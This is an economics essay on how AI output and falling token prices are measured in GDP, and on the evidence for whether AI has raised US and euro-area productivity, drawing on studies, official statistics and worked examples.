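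The price customers paid hardly changed in 2025. On OpenRouter it stayed near $1 per million tokens sent and between $2 and $4 per million tokens received. Customers used the savings to move to better models. The score of the model that produced the median token rose from 30 to 44 out of 100.

Demirer and colleagues regressed price on score for 152 models, a method statisticians use to adjust for quality, and found that each extra point went with a 3.9% higher price. Fourteen extra points therefore correspond to a price about 1.7 times as high. Since the average price was flat, the quality-adjusted price fell about 40%, a large drop but much smaller than 94%.

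The table applies each measure to the same 2.4-fold growth in spending. The annual rates and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures, except in the first row.

| Price measure | Annual fall in token price | After allowing for longer answers | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at each score (Korinek and McKelvey) | 35-fold | 16-fold | 39-fold |
| GPT-4-level models, 2023 to 2025 (*AI Token Futures Market*) | 6.3-fold | 2.9-fold | 7-fold |
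| Token prices, 2020 to 2026 (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | 2.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Regression on scores, 2025 (from Demirer and colleagues) | 1.7-fold | Not applied | 4-fold |
| Average price paid, 2025 (Demirer and colleagues) | None | Not applied | 2.4-fold |

The estimate in the last row is too low because it ignores improvements in quality, and the one in the first row is probably too high because few customers pay the lowest price. Growth of three to seven times a year is more plausible, which is still much faster than in any other large industry.

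Even a perfect measure of capability would not show what AI is worth to its users. On the blog Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor points out that extra speed and power may matter a lot up to some point and much less beyond it. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails gains little when the chatbot gets better at hard mathematics. Most token use is well below the frontier. In December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 60 or less, while the best scored over 70.

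Longer answers also account for only part of the cost of a task. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, reread their growing notes at each step and use more tokens whenever they fail and retry. PitchBook (2026) concludes that the price per token is almost no guide to what such a task costs. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens for a job that an older model did in one answer, a tenfold fall in the token price leaves the cost of the job unchanged. The agent may do the job better, which would again need a quality adjustment.

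### Margins, rental prices and training

Korinek and McKelvey measure spending by what computing costs and prices by what customers pay. This works only if profit margins are stable. Suppose a company spends $100 on computing and sells the results for $200. The next year it spends and produces the same amount but charges $100 to win customers. Costs are unchanged and the price has halved, so the method shows output doubling even though output has not changed.

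*AI Token Futures Market* reports that some providers sell below the cost of running the models. But Korinek and McKelvey cite modest positive margins for the industry as a whole, which suggests that margins have not collapsed generally. A one-off halving would cut one year's growth from 39-fold to about 19-fold. Companies could not repeat that every year, so shrinking margins can't explain most of the fall in prices.

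Korinek and McKelvey also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant. Their estimate of spending growth is therefore too high if rents for older chips fell between 2023 and 2025, and too low if rents rose. For example, a 30% rise in rents in one year would raise spending growth from 2.4-fold to 3.1-fold.

The assumption that half of all computing goes to training does not affect the estimated growth in output for customers, because any constant share cancels out. It does affect average growth for the whole industry, which would be about 1,700% a year if 30% of computing served customers and about 2,900% if 70% did. A change in the share during a year would matter more. If the share serving customers rose from 40% to 60%, their use would end the year 50% higher than if it had stayed at 40%.

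### A sector's share times its growth

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American growth would have been at most two percentage points higher in 2024 and four higher in 2025 if all AI quality improvements had passed directly into final output.

The usual way to estimate a sector's effect on the economy is to multiply its size by its improvement. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that, in a competitive economy,

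growth in the economy's TFP ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in the industry's TFP

summed over all industries. If an industry with sales of 1% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, the economy's TFP rises by about 0.1%. The formula uses total sales, including sales to other firms, because a cheaper input also helps the customers who use it.

This rule is reliable for small changes, but when output grows 24-fold in a year, the result depends heavily on which year's prices are used. In 2023 prices, AI production rose from $37 billion to nearly $900 billion in 2024, or 3% of GDP. In 2024 prices, it rose from about $4 billion to $90 billion, or 0.3%. The table gives rough calculations for both years.

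| Prices used as weights | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 3.0 points | 7.0 points |
| End of the period | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Geometric mean of the two | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Geometric mean, updated each quarter | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

The geometric mean, which the BEA uses, gives results close to Korinek and McKelvey's two and four points. Updating the weights every quarter cuts those results by more than half, because the calculation no longer values December's output at the previous year's prices. So even if the 24-fold growth were right, the upper bound would be sensitive to a technical choice that hardly matters for most industries.

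The bound also assumes that better AI becomes final output, but businesses buy most tokens. Suppose a law firm spends $100 on tokens in each of two years while their price halves, and statisticians miss the price drop. They understate growth in both the lab's real output and the firm's use of tokens, so the lab's contribution to GDP is too low and the law firm's is too high by the same amount. Total GDP is still right, and it rises only if the firm does more or better work for its clients.

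Failing to measure a fall in AI prices therefore directly affects GDP only where AI is a final product. Individuals bought about $8 billion of services from OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, or 0.1% of GDP. For large price changes, economists multiply this share by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the price changed, which is 2.8 for a 16-fold fall. Missing the whole fall would understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Training counts as investment and was about 0.36% of GDP in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey's figures. Missing its efficiency gains would understate growth by another 0.4 points.

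Together these come to about 0.7 points a year, but that total relies on the fastest price falls in the literature and combines two different years. If prices for consumers fell 1.7-fold, the consumer part would be 0.05 points. Sales to foreign businesses would add to the total. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that the error is large enough today to change the headline figures materially.

### Semiconductors and the internet

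Economists had the same argument about earlier technologies. Official price indexes understated the fall in semiconductor prices even when the steady improvement of chips was well understood. The American consumer price index took years to include mobile phones, and the delay overstated inflation in telephone services by about 2.3 percentage points a year. Assuming those services made up 2% of household spending, this added about 0.05 points to measured overall inflation.

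When productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s, some economists suspected that GDP was missing the value of free online services. Korinek and McKelvey cite two studies, by David Byrne and colleagues in 2016 and Chad Syverson in 2017. Both concluded that the measurement error was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it was not largest in the countries where productivity had slowed most.

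Falling prices also kept these industries small relative to the economy. Semiconductors remained a modest and fairly stable share of GDP while their real output grew rapidly, because each generation of chips cost much less for the same performance. AI has not followed this pattern so far. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the value of AI computing rose from about 0.13% of American GDP in 2023 to 0.7% in 2025, even though prices were falling much faster than chip prices ever did.

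It is unclear how long spending can keep rising while token prices fall. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider cuts the price of a model by 1%, it sells just over 1% more of that model's tokens. Some of those extra sales come from rival providers, so total sales across the market rise by less. This suggests that price cuts alone do not raise total spending much in the short run. Better models and new uses, such as coding agents, must have driven most of the growth in spending.

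### Why slow sectors limit the total

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as when it was written. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As productivity rises in some parts of the economy, spending and workers shift towards the parts where it doesn't, and those parts increasingly determine overall growth.

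A simple formula shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose AI makes some tasks g times as productive, those tasks make up a share s of all costs, and the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. Then output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/g)

If AI affects tasks that account for 20% of costs, doubling productivity in those tasks raises output by 11%, a tenfold gain raises it by 22%, and a 39-fold gain raises it by 24%. No gain, however large, could raise it by more than 25%. After the first tenfold gain, the AI tasks make up only 2.4% of total costs, so another tenfold gain adds only about 2% to output.

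Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) used Hulten's rule to estimate the effect of AI on TFP over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that firms could profitably use AI in about 4.6% of tasks and would save an average of about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. The method is sound for changes of that size, but the inputs came from studies of early AI tools. If firms used AI in 20% of tasks and saved 30%, the same method would give a rise of 6%.

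In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which machines take over more tasks over time. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that doing more of one only partly makes up for doing another badly. Growth accelerates slowly because the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others. Output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

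Korinek and McKelvey accept that these limits applied to semiconductors and the internet. Faster chips and free websites made workers more productive, but people still had to do the work, which limited the gains. They argue that AI could be different because it may replace labour. In the formula, AI would then raise s as well as g, since each task AI learns to do stops being a bottleneck.

If AI could do all desk work, and that work made up half of all costs, output could at most double. Spread over 20 years, a doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is more than the American economy's usual growth rate. The bottleneck argument is therefore compatible with a large effect from AI. It implies that the effect depends much more on how quickly AI takes over new kinds of work than on how cheap it becomes at the work it already does.

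Korinek and McKelvey also expect prices to behave differently if AI replaces workers. Buyers now compare a model with last year's model, but they would start to compare it with a wage. AI prices might then stop falling or even rise, and the growth in AI output would appear in GDP, possibly abruptly. They think central banks should prepare for this. However, if many companies can sell equally good AI, competition will push its price towards the cost of computing, whatever the replaced worker earned. Prices would stay near wages only if chips or electricity were too scarce to meet demand.

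### Token prices in 2026

Token prices fell slowly in early 2026 and then much faster. YipitData, which tracks about $20 billion a year of companies' cloud spending as well as OpenRouter, found that the effective price of tokens fell only 6% between January and the end of May. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the price firms pay per token had dropped 41% since March, according to data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending. The periods overlap, so either most of the drop came after May or Ramp's customers got larger reductions. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that several public price indexes had fallen sharply, though none covers the whole market.

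A fall of 41% in about half a year is roughly 65% at an annual rate, or nearly threefold. Ramp's figure is not directly comparable with the 97% fall in Korinek and McKelvey's index, because it is an average of what firms pay and can fall when they switch to weaker models. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed a drop in another index of average spending to a split between a few technology companies, which buy the most advanced AI, and the rest of the economy, which uses cheaper "everyday" models. In July, list prices for a million tokens of output ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook. A firm that moves from Mythos 5 to Muse Spark 1.1 cuts its price per token by more than 90%, but part of that drop reflects lower quality.

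Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose during the year while token prices fell. Weak demand for AI would normally lower both. This combination fits better with strong demand for computing, more efficient models and tougher competition among sellers. It also means that Korinek and McKelvey could not simply extend their method to 2026. Assuming constant rents would understate spending, and margins may have changed too, since companies are paying more for computing and charging less for tokens.

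### Official plans for AI accounts

The United States has no official AI industry, and AI production is spread across several sectors, of which the information industry is one of the most important (BEA 2026). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, estimate that companies making AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. The price index for software therefore affects measured growth more than it used to, and revised software prices contributed to the upward revision to third-quarter GDP in November 2026.

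When an activity is spread across industries, statisticians can measure it in a satellite account, a separate set of tables that follows the same rules as GDP. The BEA has done this for the marine economy (1.8% of GDP in 2022) and the digital economy (10%). Highfill and colleagues describe three steps: choose which products count, estimate how much of each product category to include, and trace the production to industries. The second step is the hardest for AI because the BEA's detailed tables, which have separate entries for three kinds of blade for powered circular saws, have none for AI chips, AI software or AI research.

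Highfill and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with company accounts, commercial data and counts of data scientists and similar workers in each industry. A government survey included questions about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 companies reported some, but it has not included them consistently since. Adding new questions to official surveys would take years.

In June 2026 the BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. They will include data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. The total will not be directly comparable with Korinek and McKelvey's $251 billion figure, which leaves out construction because their imaginary island buys its data centres from outside.

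Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is planning a similar account. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, lists the products the ONS considers relevant and the problems still to solve, including who owns AI assets and in which country. Britain currently follows international rules from 2008 that do not mention AI, though the 2025 edition mentions it along with data and cloud computing.

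A satellite account would show how much companies spend on AI and where, but statisticians would also need a price index to measure how much real output has grown. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) call on statistical agencies to start such accounts now. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they also want companies to share data on how computing is split between training and use. Researchers at Brookings propose an index of AI use by industry and region that would combine surveys with usage data from the companies that sell AI. Those companies already know what each customer buys and at what price, so they could supply most of the data needed for a proper price index.

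## Whether productivity has risen because of AI

Businesses buy most of the tokens that AI labs sell, so AI could add most to growth through what those businesses produce with them. That effect would appear in labour productivity. American output per hour has grown faster than usual since 2023, but economists can trace little of the increase to AI.

### Output per hour in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce roughly three-quarters of GDP. Their output rose 4.9% and hours worked did not change.

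A month earlier the estimate was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Nearly all of the revision came from a higher estimate of output. About a third of the upward revision to GDP reflected lower measured inflation rather than more spending, so some of the extra productivity comes from new price data.

| Quarter | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
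|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 4.9% (first estimate) |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.8%, then 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| First quarter 2026 | 0.8% (estimate in May) |
| Second quarter 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3.6%, then 4.9% |

The 2025 estimates come from The Productivity Institute, Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Musalem quoted the 1.6% and 0.8% figures in May.

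Productivity growth is too volatile for one quarter to mean much. Productivity grew 2.4% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, which implies that growth averaged only about 1.3% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. For 2025 as a whole, growth was 2.1% or 2.2%, depending on the estimate.

Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but close to the 2.2% a year since 1947. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also reports that productivity grew 3.3% a year during the computer boom, from 1996 to 2004.

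The timing makes it hard to credit AI with higher productivity, because the average since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT came out. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that came before generative AI. Musalem attributes it mainly to firms investing in many kinds of automation when labour and other costs rose quickly after the pandemic.

Over the year to the third quarter, productivity fell 0.1% in manufacturing but rose 5% in non-financial corporations, twice as fast as in nonfarm business as a whole. Statisticians build the corporate figure from companies' incomes, and profits per unit of output rose 18.7% over the year. Either the nonfarm business figure is missing some growth or later data will bring the corporate figure down.

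The count of hours may also be wrong. Employers usually include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that the agency later uses to correct its totals. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* notes that this would bias productivity estimates. If the corrected totals missed another 0.3% of hours this year, for example, productivity growth would look 0.3 points too high.

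### How a data centre raises productivity

A data centre raises output per hour by adding capital, even if nobody who uses it works any better.

Suppose an economy produces $100,000 of output in 1,000 hours of work, and a third of the income goes to the owners of capital. A company opens a data centre that earns $2,000 a year and needs almost no staff. Hours stay the same, and the capital available per hour rises by 6% (2,000 ÷ 33,333). Because capital earns a third of income, it contributes two percentage points to growth in output per hour. The rest of that growth is total factor productivity (TFP), and how it changes depends on the data centre's customers.

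| Who buys the computing | Growth in output per hour | From capital | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 2% | 2 points | 0 |
| Law firms, which bill clients $3,000 more with the same staff | 3% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Law firms, which bill no more than before | 0% | 2 points | −2 points |

In the first row, productivity rises 2% although no user of AI has become more efficient. Users get more out of their time only in the second row. The last row matters during a building boom because data centres reduce measured TFP if they sit idle or their customers gain nothing.

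Building a data centre raises output per hour even before it opens, because investment counts as output and expensive equipment takes little labour to install. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's note, attributes much of the recent improvement in productivity to this effect, noting that GDP kept growing while net hiring was close to zero.

AI investment has a limited effect on measured productivity growth because much of the equipment is imported. Net of imports, it has added about 0.4 points to annual GDP growth, or roughly 0.5 points to business output growth. Productivity grew 2.4% over the past year, 0.9 points above its 2007–19 average of 1.5%. AI investment would explain 0.5 points of that difference if the extra output had required no extra labour. It did require some, so the true contribution is smaller.

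The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits productivity growth into contributions from capital, qualifications and TFP. The 2025 figures are preliminary, from March, and two of the 2007–19 figures are calculated from the agency's averages. The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 2007–19 average | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
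| From capital per hour | about 0.6 points | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| From workers' qualifications | about 0.3 points | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| From TFP | 0.6 points | 1.5 | 0.8 |

TFP growth halved between 2024 and 2025, while AI use was spreading quickly. In 2025 it was still 0.2 percentage points above its pre-pandemic average, and capital's contribution to productivity growth was about 0.3 points above its own average. Investment explains only part of the higher contribution from capital. Capital per hour grew 2.3% in 2025, compared with 1.8% a year in 2007–19, and about 0.2 points of that difference came from slower growth in hours worked.

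The 2025 split probably attributes too much to TFP. The agency normally tracks 90 types of asset, but for the latest year it uses only six, one of which covers all business equipment. A server lasts about five years, so it has to earn more per dollar each year than a machine that lasts twenty, which is why the detailed data give it more weight. The six-type version misses a shift from long-lived machines to servers, so it understates capital and overstates TFP, which is calculated as the remainder.

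### Working harder or working better

TFP also rises when people and machines are busier, which economists call higher utilisation. A restaurant that serves 80 tables a night instead of 60, with the same cooks and ovens, has higher output per hour and higher TFP, even though its methods haven't improved. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, explains that the San Francisco Fed tries to strip out such effects because more effort is another input.

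Nobody observes effort directly, so the San Francisco Fed infers it from hours per worker, using a method that Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball published in 2006. Hours indicate effort because firms that need more from their staff tend to lengthen the working week and speed up the work at the same time. The bank's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these quarterly figures, as of August. The averages in the last column are calculated from them.

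| Annual rate, % | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.1 |
| Utilisation | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| TFP without utilisation | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.4 |

On this measure, the underlying efficiency of American business fell slightly over the year. All of the growth in TFP came from using workers and machines more intensively. The two worst quarters were the first two of 2026, when the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from about $10 billion to $18 billion a quarter.

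The fall over these two quarters is more likely to come from errors in the data or in the estimate of effort than from a real decline in productivity, because firms do not lose know-how at a rate of 2% a year. The method was also not designed for an economy in which servers are a growing share of capital, since hours per worker are a poor guide to how busy a data centre is.

Since August the Bureau of Economic Analysis has also revised the GDP figures behind the table, raising its growth estimates for the first two quarters of 2026 and lowering the one for the last quarter of 2025. Together these revisions add roughly 0.3 points to business output growth over the four quarters. With these revisions and no other changes, TFP without utilisation would have fallen by about 0.1%.

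The strong third quarter of 2026 will not change four-quarter TFP growth much. With business output up 5.1%, hours down 0.2% and capital growing at its recent pace, TFP grew at an annual rate of about 3.7% in the quarter, before any adjustment for utilisation. But the same quarter a year earlier, which drops out of the four-quarter figure, was almost as strong (3.52%). That leaves growth over four quarters between 1% and 1.5%.

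Li uses the same series for a longer period. From early 2023 to mid-2026, output per hour in business grew 2.5% a year. Capital and utilisation together contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their contribution in 2005–22. TFP adjusted for utilisation contributed 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 in 2005–22 and 2 in 1996–2004.

The two agencies use different methods and periods, but both find that total factor productivity (TFP) growth has improved by about 0.2 percentage points a year. A large gain among AI's users is therefore unlikely, unless something else was lowering TFP growth at the same time.

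### Experiments on single tasks

The best evidence that AI makes people more productive comes from experiments. One gave half of a group of professionals, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT for writing tasks of medium difficulty. Those with access took 40% less time and their work scored 18% higher for quality, with the largest gains among the weaker writers. Another study followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, which raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, cites both in a 2026 speech.

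Goldman Sachs found a similar effect, about 30%, in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity in the economy as a whole (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) warned that the quality of work can stagnate or get worse when the task is beyond what the model does well, or when people rely on the model too much.

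A rough calculation shows why large gains on tasks can be hard to see in the national figures. Suppose one worker in five uses AI for a tenth of the working week and does that work in 30% less time. The time saved is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6% of all hours. These inputs are hypothetical, but each is typical of the surveys below or higher. If the change took three years, it would add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and only if workers used all the saved time to produce more.

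Doing one task faster often doesn't get the product finished sooner, because other steps hold it up. Most of the experiments also involve information work, as Soto and colleagues note, so they are a poor guide to construction or transport.

### What firms report

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI, mostly because they ask different questions. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large, representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. By late 2026 about a quarter had, and large firms use it more than small ones. Surveys that ask about any use by employees give much higher figures. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that by late 2024 nearly 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 said they used AI tools.

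In the widest survey of AI's effects, Ivan Yotzov and co-authors questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia (IP Carrier's *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026)). Around 70% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only about an hour and a half a week. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

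That forecast amounts to about 0.5 points a year, in the lower part of the range of economists' published estimates that Lane summarises. Acemoglu estimates less than 0.1 points a year. The OECD expects 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries with high adoption. In 2023, Goldman Sachs projected about 1.5 points, and McKinsey projected up to 3.4, including the effect of other kinds of automation.

Corporate executives did report gains in a second American survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with their companies' results. Fortune (2026) reports that the gains executives perceived were larger than those the researchers found in measures such as revenue. The researchers think the extra output is still to come. It is just as possible that executives overestimate a tool they have paid for, and the survey alone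 isn't enough to tell which is true.

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, about 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. This is weak evidence that AI has raised productivity, since investors reward such talk with higher share prices.

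As with Bain's survey of companies that had invested in AI, the two executive surveys can both be accurate, because a few heavy users may gain a lot while the typical firm gains nothing.

### Comparing industries

Soto and colleagues check whether productivity is growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI. Their high-exposure group is information, finance, and professional and business services. The middle group is manufacturing, trade, education and health, and the low-exposure group is transport, hospitality, construction and utilities. They calculate each group's productivity growth by subtracting growth in hours from growth in real value added.

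Productivity grows faster in the high-exposure group, but it already did before generative AI, and the gaps between the three groups have changed little. The paper concludes that gains on individual tasks have not yet added up to broader productivity gains.

Li reaches nearly the same result with a different method, comparing each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution in 2006–19. According to the Census survey, AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. The contribution of professional services rose more than that of any other industry, but the contributions of the other three did not grow faster than before.

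Two studies find more of an effect. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses the detailed industry data behind GDP. In its main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread, a serious weakness in a study of a technology only a few years old. In the model, AI is also associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. Studies of hiring find the opposite for the young, so the model may be picking up something other than AI.

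The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information industry has grown much faster since generative AI appeared than it did before, and much faster than productivity in the whole economy. This is the clearest departure from trend in the industry data. But the information industry includes software publishers and companies that process and host data, which sell AI as well as use it.

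When a cloud company rents out more servers with the same staff, its output per hour rises for the reason given in the first row of the data-centre example. Its real output also depends on the price index for software, which statisticians have just revised. The industry makes up only about 5% of GDP, so if its productivity were growing five percentage points faster than usual, that would add about 0.25 points to national growth.

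### Are the gains already visible?

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI was already raising American productivity. Revised data had just shown that employers added about 400,000 fewer jobs than first reported while GDP stayed strong, which implied more output per worker. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade. In his view, firms had finished the expensive early stage of adopting AI and were starting to profit from it. A month later, Imas also changed position in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, because the national data showed signs of AI after a large upward revision.

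The 2.7% estimate of productivity growth in 2025 relied on a forecast that GDP had grown 3.7% in the fourth quarter. GDP growth for that quarter is now estimated at 0.2%, and official figures in March put productivity growth for the year at 2.1%. The government shutdown explains part of the shortfall, but the episode shows how risky it is to date a change in trend from the latest quarter.

The figures for late 2026 strengthen the argument that AI has raised productivity. Over the past year, output rose 2.6% while hours worked rose 0.2%, and corporate productivity rose 5%. Repeat purchases of AI services also suggest that businesses get some benefit from them.

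Several findings count against AI as the cause of faster productivity growth. Growth picked up before firms had AI tools, came mostly through capital and busier workers, and was not generally concentrated in the industries that use AI most. Most executives report no effect from AI. According to Musalem, St. Louis Fed staff used a model in which the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth, and estimated a 25% probability that it was in a high-growth period in the first quarter of 2026. The strong third quarter will have raised that estimate.

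On the evidence up to the middle of 2026, the sceptics have the stronger case, at least on whether AI explains the pickup in productivity, but they have not shown that AI has had no effect. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year fits the experiments, the surveys and the improvement in TFP, and the quarterly data are too noisy to rule it out.

### The productivity J-curve

AI could also be helping firms in ways that the statistics miss at first. To get much out of a new technology, firms have to retrain people, reorganise work and clean up their data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this but rarely count the result as investment. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises steeply, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve.

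A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and annual sales of $10 million. For a year, five employees redesign how it handles claims, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Measured productivity falls 5%, although the firm has also produced $0.5 million worth of better organisation. Two years later the same 100 people produce $11 million. Measured productivity is now 10% above where it began, but this overstates the gain because some of the output is the return on the earlier $0.5 million. At a 20% annual return, including wear and tear, that return is $0.1 million, so the true gain is 9%.

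For the whole economy, the amount by which official figures understate TFP growth is approximately

(unmeasured investment ÷ output) × its growth − (income from unmeasured capital ÷ output) × growth of that capital

Suppose, using invented figures, that firms spend 1% of output on reorganising for AI and increase that spending by 50% in a year. Leaving this investment out of measured output lowers measured productivity growth by 0.5 points. If the returns on past reorganisation equal 0.4% of output and the stock of it grows by 25%, those returns add 0.1 points, so measured growth is 0.4 points too low. Once the spending levels off, the first effect disappears and measured growth is 0.1 points too high. The dip therefore lasts only while the spending is growing quickly.

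The J-curve predicts that TFP will fall during heavy AI investment, but TFP would also fall if the investment were wasted, as in the last row of the data-centre table. Distinguishing investment that will eventually raise productivity from wasted investment requires another test.

One test is whether firms that adopt AI do worse than similar firms at first and better later, with larger eventual gains for those that spent more on reorganising. The surveys of executives could provide the data if the same firms answered every year and reported their spending on training and consultants. Researchers would have to match the answers to sales and hours from tax or payroll records, because executives' own estimates of productivity are in doubt.

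A second test is to estimate the missing investment and add it to output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson did this for earlier technologies using share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings, machines and software, the difference may be the value of its organisation, which the accounts leave out. This method is unreliable during a boom because it would count any bubble in AI share prices as investment.

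If the theory is right, the gains must also appear eventually. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up around 1996. The same nine-year delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the pickup in 2031. San Francisco Fed researchers quoted in Fortune think a boom may already be under way that "will only become clear in retrospect", as in the mid-1990s. The wait could be shorter, because firms can use AI on computers they already own and Lane cites evidence that new technologies now spread faster.

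Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) consider how long the gains might last by asking whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity until everyone had one. The dynamo led to decades of further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. The J-curve mainly applies to technologies like the dynamo, because factories had to be redesigned around electric motors before they gained much.

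### Employment as a check

Job growth is an independent check on the hours behind the productivity figures. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 0.5% on a total of roughly 159 million. If hours had risen at that rate instead of staying flat, productivity would have grown about 4.4%, not 4.9%. The jobs and hours data cover slightly different workers and periods, so a gap of this size is not alarming.

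Slow hiring doesn't show that AI is replacing people. Li notes that unemployment has stayed near 4.1% since late 2024 while job growth declined, which means that labor supply and demand slowed together. If AI were causing the slowdown, workers in jobs exposed to AI should be losing them. Lane reports that two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among these workers since late 2022, though there were signs that firms were hiring fewer young people. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on employment as small and mixed.

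The division of income has changed more than employment. Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Growth that comes from data centres would reduce workers' share, since data centres' income goes almost entirely to their owners, but so would higher profit margins in industries unrelated to AI.

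### The euro area

Europe has had a much smaller investment boom, so the effects of using AI are easier to isolate there. Lane reports that the share of euro-area employees who use AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Of 5,000 firms in a European Central Bank survey, two-thirds said that their employees use AI, but only 7% use it significantly. Most use it to improve existing processes, and fewer use it to cut staff costs or develop products. Firms that use little or no AI cite a lack of skills, ethical concerns and incompatible systems.

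One study that Lane cites finds that firms in the European Union that adopted AI became 4% more productive without cutting jobs. If only the 7% of firms that make significant use of AI gained this much, and they were of average size, the economy would be 0.3% more productive. If every firm whose employees use AI gained 4%, the economy would be 2.7% more productive, which would be hard to miss in the data over a few years. The study attributes the gain to more capital per worker, not to higher total factor productivity, so the firms had to invest to get it.

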